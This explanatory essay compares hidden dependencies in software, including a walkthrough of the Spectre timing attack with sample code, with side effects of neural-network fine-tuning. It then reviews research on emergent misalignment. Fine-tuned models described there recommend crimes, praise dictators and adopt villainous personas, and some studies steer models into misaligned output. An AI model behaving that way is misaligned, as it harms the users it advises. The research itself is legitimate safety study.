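In a 2006 paper, *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compared Linux with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a commercial product. Mozilla's first version was significantly less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux. Comparing Linux with Mozilla provides weak evidence about good design, since an operating system and a browser do different jobs. The redesign is more informative because it concerns one product, and it suggests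 that developers can make a large program more modular if they set out to do so.

The improvement may not have lasted. Almossawi (2013) found in *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* that the propagation cost of Firefox, Mozilla's later browser, rose from 4.02% in version 1.0 to 24.24% in version 5.0.

To control for differences in function, the 2012 study compared pairs of products that did the same job. In each pair, a loosely organised open-source community had developed one product and a smaller, more tightly organised team the other. The researchers treated each source file as a module.

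| Kind of product | Open-source community | Tightly organised team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.74% | MyBooks, 47.14% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.25% | StarWriter, 41.77% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.62% | StarCalc, 54.31% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.18% | Solaris, 22.59% |
| Operating system of similar size | Linux, 7.21% | XNU, 24.83% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.30% | Berkeley DB, 43.23% |

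The products from tightly organised teams had between two and six times the propagation cost of their counterparts. The sample is small, and the researchers could include only products whose code they could obtain. Still, the differences are large enough to show that a program's job does not determine how tangled it is. The number of direct connections does not determine this either. Gnumeric had a higher density of direct connections than StarCalc, but a change could reach less than half the share of files it could in StarCalc, because Gnumeric's connections formed fewer long chains.

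Even in the modular programs, a change to one file can reach many others. Linux's propagation cost of 7.18% means that a change to one file could, on average, reach about 480 of its 6,675 files. In Solaris, it could reach about 2,700 of 12,081.

These figures are only a rough guide to how often changes cause trouble. MacCormack and colleagues counted a dependency only where one file called a function in another, so they would have missed the global variable in the example and reported 7 of 16 pairs both times. They would also have missed dependencies that arise through files on disk or competition for memory. The figures can also overstate the trouble, because most changes do not spread through every dependency. If a programmer edits C and keeps to its interface, B and A should still work. Propagation cost is closer to a measure of how much of a program is exposed if the interfaces fail.

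### Where the guarantees stop

Interfaces usually specify what a function returns, but rarely how long it takes or how much memory it uses. Parnas designed his sorting module to hide from users when the sorting happened, but they could have detected it by timing their requests. Requests are fast if the module has sorted everything in advance, and slower if it searches for each item when asked. A program that depends on fast requests could therefore fail when the module's method changes, even though the module still meets its interface specification.

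Engineers can specify time and memory use, but doing so takes work. In seL4, a program needs explicit authority over free memory before it can use that memory to create new kernel objects. The seL4 team also calculated the longest time each request to the kernel could take. This required a separate tool with its own detailed model of the hardware, because the proof of functional correctness does not cover time.

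Few interfaces go that far, and in January 2018 researchers disclosed an attack, Spectre, that took advantage of this. It affected processors from all the major manufacturers. Modern processors save time by guessing. When a program reaches a test, the processor may guess the result and start on the next instructions before it knows the answer. If the guess is wrong, it discards the work, and according to the processor's specification the program continues as if the work had never been done. Consider this code, which checks that a position lies within a list before reading it:

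```
if (i < length)
    y = table[list[i] * 512];
```

An attacker first supplies many valid values of i, so that the processor starts predicting that the test will succeed. Then the attacker supplies a value far beyond the end of the list, chosen so that `list[i]` is a secret elsewhere in memory. The processor wrongly predicts success, reads the secret, and uses it to choose which table entry to fetch. When the test fails, the processor discards the results, but the entry remains in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each table entry. The cached entry is the fastest to read, and its position reveals the secret.

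The code is correct and the processor meets its specification, but the boundary still fails because the specification describes the values that programs compute and omits the time they take. A proof that assumes the hardware matches such a specification cannot rule out the timing leak.

Spectre exposed secrets rather than causing a regression, but engineers responded to it much as they would to a hidden dependency. Once they knew that the secrets leaked through the processor's guesses and the cache, they could add instructions that stop the processor from guessing at vulnerable points. They had to find those points first, and the added instructions slowed some programs.

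## Why does one update to a neural network change its behaviour on unrelated inputs?

Each training step can adjust every weight in the network to improve the answers to a few examples, so training has no equivalent of editing one function in a program. The network then uses the adjusted weights for all its other inputs, and a short calculation shows how much the output for any one of them will change.

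### The effect of one small step

Suppose a network outputs a single number, and we want to correct that number for an input x. A loss measures how wrong the output is, for example as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. For each weight, we can calculate how fast the output at x would change if we raised that weight slightly and kept the others fixed. The list of these rates is the gradient of the output at x, written g(x).

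Let s be the slope of the loss at x, meaning how fast the loss rises as the output rises. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

change in weights = −h × s × g(x)

The step size h is a small number that engineers choose. Another input, y, has its own gradient, g(y). To estimate how the output at y changes, we multiply the change in each weight by the matching entry of g(y) and add up the results:

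change in output at y ≈ −h × s × g(x)·g(y)

The dot stands for the inner product of the two gradients, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The estimate leaves out a remainder that shrinks with the square of h. If there is something to correct at x, s is not zero, and the output at y stays the same to first order only if the inner product is zero, meaning the two gradients are at right angles.

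A model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is small enough to check by hand. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input itself. The weights start at 2 and 1, and we want to raise the output at (1, 0) from 2 to 3. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −1, so a step of size 1 changes the weights by (1, 0), to 3 and 1.

| Input | Inner product with (1, 0) | Output before | Output after |
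|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There is no remainder here because the output is linear in the weights. If 2 was the right answer for (0.6, 0.8), correcting the output for the other input has caused a regression at (0.6, 0.8).

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, does the same calculation for networks that output a list of probabilities, and tests it on a network that reads handwritten digits. After one step on an image of a 4, the network gave more probability to the answer "4" when shown a 9, but its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. The step was unusually large, to make the effect visible. People also see a 4 as more similar to a 9 than to a 0, but the inner product measures similarity for the network, which may not match ours. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) defined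 the similarity of two inputs by how well a network distinguishes them.

This side effect also makes training useful. A training step on one image of a 4 improves the network's answers on other 4s it has never seen, because their gradients overlap with the first image's. If the gradients of all inputs were orthogonal, a network could only memorise its training examples.

*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) concludes from the symmetry of the inner product that two examples give the model equal information about each other. Dependencies in programs usually run one way. An update to lodash broke the chatbot plugin that used it, but no edit to the plugin could have broken lodash. In a network, if correcting the model's manners can disturb its arithmetic, correcting its arithmetic can also disturb its manners, although the size of each effect also depends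 on how large the error was.

The first-order description is reliable for one small step but is a rougher guide to a whole fine-tuning run, because the gradients change over its many steps. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language tasks and found that the description often held when the task was posed as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work had mostly assumed that fine-tuning stays close to this description without measuring how close. Its method keeps the model close by penalising movement away from the original weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the description to chatbots that refuse harmless requests, but only to the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer, to keep the calculation manageable.

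### Why directions overlap

We can connect gradients to representations by looking at a single layer. The effect of a weight on the output is the activation coming into it multiplied by the influence of the unit it feeds. If we multiply these effects for two inputs and add them up over the layer's weights, the inner product splits into two factors:

overlap of gradients = overlap of incoming activations × overlap of influences on the output

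*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) derives a similar result for language models. When two answers concentrate on separate hidden dimensions, their gradients barely overlap, even if both are correct.

A network could therefore avoid much interference by giving every feature, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog", its own direction at right angles to the rest. But a layer with d dimensions has room for only d such directions. If we draw two arrows at right angles on a flat sheet of paper, any third arrow must point partly along or against at least one of them. This is why the directions of features in superposition must overlap.

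Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is often absent from the data. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

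Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so unit vectors pointing to them from the centre have an inner product of 0.31, the cosine of that angle. When one feature is present, it therefore also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. This causes little error if features are rarely present together, and the network can filter out some of the false signals. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what carried over to real networks.

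Some evidence from real language models now exists. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied four families of open models, with up to about 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A model may have more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. If n directions of length 1 share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

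√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.015. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the model width d increased, which broadly matched the theory.

This evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues measured only tokens, and only in the last layer, where the model chooses its next token. The features that matter for behaviour, such as flattery or deceit, are not single tokens. Researchers know what the tokens are, but they have to estimate the directions of features inside a model from its activations, and the estimates are hard to check. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a worrying experiment on sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features. Researchers forced the tool's directions to stay close to their random starting values, and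 it still scored almost as well as a fully trained one on several tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

### Three kinds of sharing

Two behaviours can share weights, directions or a whole computation. An update has different consequences in each case, though people often conflate the three.

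Shared weights need not cause interference. In the two-weight model, the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) both use both weights. To raise the output at (0.6, 0.8) by 1, a training step adds 0.6 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second. At (−0.8, 0.6), these changes contribute −0.48 and +0.48, which cancel. Similarly, Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron, an individual unit of a layer, can respond to several features even when their directions are orthogonal, because those directions may not line up with the neurons. So if one neuron responds to both cats and cars, that does not show that an update about cats will affect cars.

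Overlapping directions cause interference, even between unrelated features. If an update makes a later unit respond more strongly to one corner of the pentagon, the unit's response to each neighbouring corner grows by 0.31 times as much. The features are neighbours only because the network had to fit five of them into two dimensions. With five dimensions, it could have kept them separate.

When a network reuses one computation for several tasks, an update that changes the computation for one task can affect the others, and giving the network more room would not prevent this. The best-documented example of such reuse comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier for people to interpret,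 then drew attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt.

To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out its last digit. One feature handles pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum must end in 5. This feature was also unexpectedly active in other kinds of text. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995.

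The researchers tested the citation example by intervening in the original model. When they replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to work out the date. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but it changed the answer through later features.

They found similar reuse across languages. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled multilingual were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for opposites with the features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in each language, although the researchers had to apply the new features at six times their normal strength. Only 10 of the 27 features mattered enough to appear in all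 three simplified graphs, so the sharing was less complete than the figure of 20 suggests.

This is good evidence that the model reuses some computations, but it does not show how common reuse is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. They also changed activations temporarily rather than training the model, so they did not show what an update would do. Still, if fine-tuning on citations did alter how the model combines 6 and 9, we should expect its sums to become less accurate.

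Reuse is the closest of the three to a shared dependency in software. The feature resembles a library function that an arithmetic program and a citation program both call. A programmer can search the source code for calls to the function, but the researchers found the feature's uses by looking through samples of text and may have missed many others.

### Why a dependency graph excludes so little

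In a program, a graph of which parts use which others is useful mostly because it shows which parts a change can't affect. In the earlier example of four modules, anyone changing C could skip retesting D until a programmer connected the two with a global variable.

We could draw the same kind of graph for a network by linking each behaviour to the weights it uses. Most of the networks discussed so far are dense, so nearly all their weights take part in processing every input. (The exceptions include weights leading out of a unit whose activation is zero.) The graph would therefore connect almost every behaviour to almost every other through shared weights, and the network's propagation cost would be close to 100%.

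A dependency graph of a neural network would correctly show that changing a weight can affect every behaviour that uses it. But it would show only which weights are shared, and two behaviours can share every weight without interfering. Whether they interfere depends on the inner product of their gradients, which varies with the current weights and the inputs chosen. An attribution graph is more selective, but it describes only one prompt. In software, by contrast, a module that never uses another is independent of it for every input.

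Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. Some of their layers consist of many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each input uses only a few of them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studies a small version in which a router scores the experts for each input, runs the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. An unused expert does not affect the output, so its weights have a gradient of zero for that input. If two inputs use entirely different experts, the experts' weights contribute nothing to the inner product.

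Some evidence also suggests that features overlap less in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from the activity of a single neuron. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, but in dense models the classifier usually did poorly until it could use more neurons.

However, the experts are not modules in the software sense. In a typical language model of this type, all inputs still share the router and the layers that move information between tokens. The router chooses experts separately for each token, so a long answer may use many of them. An update can also change the router and so send an input to different experts.

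### Are most overlaps too small to matter?

Companies update their models often, and most abilities survive. A natural explanation is that most overlaps are tiny. A space with n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues point out. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, so an update that raised the response along one by 1 would change the response along the other by less than 0.02.

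Measurements of gradients partly support this. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and computer code, and wrote them in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice from A to D, and JSON, a format for structured data. They then measured how closely the gradients of different sets of questions aligned in models with 1 to 13 billion weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the 280 pairs of sets that shared neither a benchmark nor a similar format averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03.

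But the same measurements show that the average is a poor guide. When two sets came from different benchmarks but had the same answer format, their alignment was about 0.4. When they contained the same questions in quite different formats, it was about zero. These figures suggest that correcting a model's multiple-choice answers on science would affect multiple-choice trivia more than science questions in a quite different format, so a team that retested only science could miss the side effects. The study covers only English questions with short or structured answers, and the researchers did not train the models to see what would break. Even so, it shows large overlaps between tasks that people would regard as unrelated.

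The argument from high dimensions assumes that directions are more or less random, but training does not arrange them that way. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a small set of features for which human ratings were available and finds that models place related features in similar directions, apparently to share information between them. Overlap may also depend on how often a feature appears. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, less frequent features had larger overlaps than the most frequent ones. If the same is true of language models, updates would most disturb the features that appear least often in ordinary tests.

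Small effects can also add up over a training run. Suppose 10,000 examples each change some unrelated output by 0.01. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel and leave a total change of about 1. If they all go the same way, the total is 100. Real training would not go that far, because the slope of the loss falls as the model learns, but this shows why the consistency of their direction matters more than the size of each overlap. Examples chosen to teach one behaviour are likely to have something else in common, and the model may learn that as well.

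Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes its behaviour broadly harmful. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and overlapping gradients may partly explain it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on insecure code and scores each training example by how similar its gradient is to the gradients of the model's later harmful answers. For a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one about 87% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was only 60%, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

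## What has been found inside models whose behaviour shifted after narrow fine-tuning?

Overlapping gradients could disturb any of a model's answers, so it helps to measure how often updates break answers before looking for the cause. Average scores can hide this damage, because a model that loses some correct answers and gains as many others scores the same as before. Researchers therefore compare two versions of a model question by question and count negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it.

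### How many answers an update breaks

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 1 and its successor, Llama 2, after fine-tuning each for the same multiple-choice test of language understanding. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72.74% for Llama 1 and 72.91% for Llama 2. But on 10.27% of all the questions, Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 was wrong, which is about one in seven of the questions Llama 1 had answered correctly. A similar number changed from wrong to right. The result shows that average accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual answers change, but it is little evidence about the effects of fine-tuning, because Llama 2 was a new base model with different weights throughout.

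Version updates also break correct answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a programming test, the older model in each pair solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the newer one failed 10 to 17 of these, or at least 8%. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the failures. Some failures were on questions where the older model had not been among its least sure, especially in harder tasks, so a team could not find them all by retesting only the least certain answers.

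Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, come closer to the problem of side effects, because they compared each model with the one from which developers had trained it. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, they found mostly low to moderate losses, with larger ones in questions about culture and general knowledge. They also subtracted the flips that lucky guesses would produce. If a model scores a before training and b afterwards on questions with k options, they expect guessing to account for this share of flips:

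flips from guessing = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

For a model that scores 70% both times on four-option questions, the correction is 3%, which is probably too small. A model that still doesn't know an answer will guess again and be wrong three times out of four, which would make the correction 7.5%. The real losses may therefore be lower than the study's estimates.

Changes in how a model answers can be larger. *CapTrack* (2026) measures the side effects of fine-tuning models for a specialised field, including changes in how much their answers cover. After the same kind of training, this coverage fell by 0.9% in Qwen models, 14.1% in Llama models and 18.5% in Gemma models.

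Ordinary updates often break a modest share of a model's answers, and nobody has shown that the broken answers have much in common. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the model's new answers to unrelated questions are harmful in a recognisably similar way, which suggests that something more specific has changed.

### Insecure code and its control

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how far the effect spreads, because the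 team could not have picked those questions for their striking answers.

The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. The two sets of code were nearly identical, so the code could not explain the difference, but the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing one to teach a class is no sign of that.

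This control is central to the debate, but it may not hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report that emergent misalignment mostly does not appear in open models trained this way. Most later experiments use bad advice instead of insecure code because it produces a stronger effect.

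### Two explanations

One explanation, which I will call the overlap explanation, is that the broad change in behaviour is a side effect of learning to write insecure code. Training moves the weights in whatever directions help with that task. Some of those directions also affect the model's answers about dictators, money or health, and many small overlaps add up.

The other explanation, the speaker explanation, is that the model already represents what kind of speaker it is. It learned from human writing that people who are reckless about one thing are often reckless about others, so a single representation of recklessness helps it predict many kinds of text. Fine-tuning on insecure code shifts that representation, which changes every behaviour that uses it.

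The gradient similarities in *Follow the Gradient* are compatible with both explanations. The gradients could overlap through many separate coincidences, or because the behaviours all use one structure. A better test is to find the supposed structure, interfere with it, and see whether the change in behaviour is still broad.

### OpenAI's persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) first shows that GPT-4o becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning not only on insecure code but also on wrong answers in any of eight other fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

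The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the model, using 2.1 million candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, each with its own direction in the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and kept the 1,000 whose activity increased most. They then steered the model with each of these features by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

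The strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and it perfectly separated those models from the well-behaved ones. This is stronger evidence than the discovery of some features that make a model sound villainous, which is unsurprising in a search through 2.1 million features. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the models' misalignment scores were still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

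Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than thousands of worked examples of bad behaviour. The researchers suggest that so little information could produce broad misalignment because the model already had a representation of misalignment. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or mentioned other characters from prompts that people use to get round safety training.

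But these findings suggest that if the model has a representation of its speaker, that representation has several parts that fine-tuning can change separately. Steering with the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features led it to state falsehoods. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

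*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that four open models contain features similar to those found in OpenAI's models. Steering with individual features produced up to 62% misaligned answers in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the models learned the features from such stories.

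Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested the speaker explanation by changing the training examples. They took the health, career and car questions from OpenAI's study and had a model answer them in an evil character. Fine-tuning on these answers made two open models much more misaligned than fine-tuning on merely incorrect advice, and hardly changed their scores on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that the character of the answers generalises more readily than their errors. However, the evil answers were also more blatantly harmful, so either explanation would predict a larger effect. The incorrect advice also produced almost no misalignment here, although it had strongly misaligned GPT-4o. Su and colleagues used smaller models and a different judge, and it is unclear which difference matters.

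### Removing and adding the speaker

All these features come from already misaligned models or from a search guided by such models. Nadaf instead looked for the structure before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether the fine-tuning depended on it.

The method gives the model the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful and cautious. Because the text is identical, any difference in activations should reflect what the model has been told about the speaker. Nadaf did this for text about code, medicine, finance and sport, and for each field kept the four directions that best captured the difference. These directions and all their combinations form a subspace.

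On a scale where 1 means identical, the four subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.513, while random subspaces of the same size would overlap by less than 0.001. The four were mostly distinct from a subspace that Nadaf built from differences in writing style. So the model seems to represent recklessness about code in much the same way as recklessness about medicine.

To remove a subspace, we subtract the part of the activations that lies in it. If h is the list of activations and u₁ to uᵣ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other that span the subspace, then

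new h = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − … − (h·uᵣ)uᵣ

Nadaf applied this throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice, so the model had to learn without those directions. Other experiments added the subspace to the original model, or removed it from the weight gradient, which limits how the weights can change but does not constrain the activations.

| Experiment | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
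| Add the subspace to the original model | 45.4% at the highest usable strength | 0.0% with nothing added, and none with a random direction |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the removal |
| Remove the subspace from the activations after fine-tuning | About 36% fewer | No reduction when removing a random subspace |

The first two results strongly support the speaker explanation, because many small overlaps scattered through the network should mostly survive the removal of a few directions that Nadaf chose before the training began. Adding the subspace at increasing strength raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent.

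The third result was that preventing the weights from changing along the subspace made no difference, even though the model needed the subspace in its activations. This may be because an update in an early layer can change other directions, and later layers then map those changes into the subspace. The comparison with the first experiment is also imperfect, because the gradient experiments trained only two of the seven types of weight matrix that the others did. Still, the directions through which a behaviour appears may be a poor guide to the weights that training changed to produce it.

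### A forecast from the first step

Nadaf also tried to predict the outcome from the first training step. The study paired each of a set of unrelated questions with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities measures how much more likely the model is to give the misaligned one. The inner product of this gap's gradient with the first training step estimates how much that step will widen the gap.

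These estimates, calculated before training, correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes that Nadaf later measured, even after 375 steps. But they mostly predicted which questions would have answers that shifted easily under any fine-tuning. Insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the teaching version did in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. A first step on harmless chat was also more closely aligned with the bad answers than a step on insecure code.

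Nadaf counts the early coupling as evidence for the speaker explanation because the coupling exists before training starts. I don't think it favours either explanation. Gradients have inner products from the start, whatever causes them to overlap, so the overlap explanation would also predict an early coupling.

Another of Nadaf's tests varied the number of subjects while keeping the total amount of bad text fixed. If the bad examples are evidence about the speaker, bad advice about four subjects should change the model more than the same amount about one. The mixture's effect was larger than expected from combining separately trained updates by one measure of the model's preferences but smaller by another, and the judged answers showed no reliable difference, so the test adds little evidence.

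### What Nadaf's results leave open

Removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model's score for giving bad advice in the trained field fell from 0.902 to zero. Deleting a library from a program would likewise remove every fault that passed through it, along with the features that used it. The removal may have stopped a narrow lesson from spreading, or it may have stopped the model from learning to play a bad adviser at all, leaving no lesson to spread. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

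The control also has a weakness. The random subspace had as many directions as the real one but probably carried much less of the model's activity, so removing it was a milder intervention. Nadaf did test whether the result depended on the subspace's partial overlap with a direction that represents the model's usual role as an assistant. Misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf excluded that direction from the removal.

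All of these results come from one author's work on one model of moderate size. Nadaf cites a partial replication by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in which the same removal reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen. But when they continually pushed a model away from the persona during training, instead of removing the persona, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the training compensated for the push. If so, engineers need to know more than which structure matters in order to control it.

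### The same attention heads

If different kinds of bad advice shift the same representation, they may do so through the same parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between tokens. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards misalignment.

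Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those from the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

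The random heads came from the same layers as the top five, so layer position does not explain the top five's effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved these heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, the transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own, as measured by that model's preference between fixed answers.

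We would expect this if the three fine-tuning runs had changed one shared mechanism. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers all came from the medical model. The three copies also began with identical weights and learned from similar kinds of reckless advice, so some agreement was likely. In the medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained after the replacement, so that part must have come through other pathways.

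### Harm from harmless examples

The best evidence for the overlap explanation comes from a different kind of side effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on advice that was sensible in its own setting. Models taught to recommend that scientists preserve and share their research data became more likely to recommend keeping or sharing the personal data of mobile app users. Similarly, training on examples about choosing farm animals by sex led models to discriminate between men and women at work.

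The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2% on privacy. Yet the models gave misaligned answers to no more than 2% of the general questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, so a team that ran only that test would have missed the problem.

Bakman and colleagues found a direction associated with the bad answers in each field, and these directions were nearly at right angles to one another. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, earlier research had found a similarity above 0.8 between directions from different training sets, so a villainous persona does not seem to be involved here. Bakman and colleagues propose an explanation much closer to the gradient calculation. A question about research data and a question about app data have similar wording and structure, so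 the original model represents them similarly. An update therefore changes both in similar ways, whether or not the same answer suits both.

They tested this by making the models' representations of the two kinds of question less alike. During fine-tuning, they subtracted the average representation of the app questions from the activations for the research questions. This substantially reduced the misalignment in most cases, but the models also learned the intended lesson somewhat less well.

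The researchers wrote the training examples to resemble the test questions, so the rates they measured do not show how often this happens by accident. But they did find a natural case in Dolly, a public set of training examples. They picked 391 Dolly examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you fear a flat tyre. Models fine-tuned on these were more willing to choose between job applicants by age, religion or disability than models fine-tuned on 391 random Dolly examples.

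This supports the idea that overlap alone can cause harm, but the overlaps in the study were few and large. For overlap to explain emergent misalignment, thousands of tiny overlaps would have to add up to a broad change in character, and the study showed nothing like that.

### Is this like changing a shared library?

Emergent misalignment resembles an update to a shared library such as lodash if fine-tuning changes one existing structure that many behaviours use. If its breadth comes from many small overlaps instead, an investigator would find no single structure that plays the library's role.

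I think the evidence moderately favours the shared-structure explanation of emergent misalignment. Several groups have found similar directions in different models, and can produce or suppress the behaviour by changing activations along them. It is less certain that fine-tuning makes the misalignment broad through those directions, because that conclusion depends heavily on Nadaf's removal experiment. The evidence for a single structure is weaker still, because OpenAI found ten features rather than one, and some misalignment remained after attention heads were replaced. None of this work explains ordinary negative flips, and context confusion shows that a harmful side effect can arise without a shared persona.

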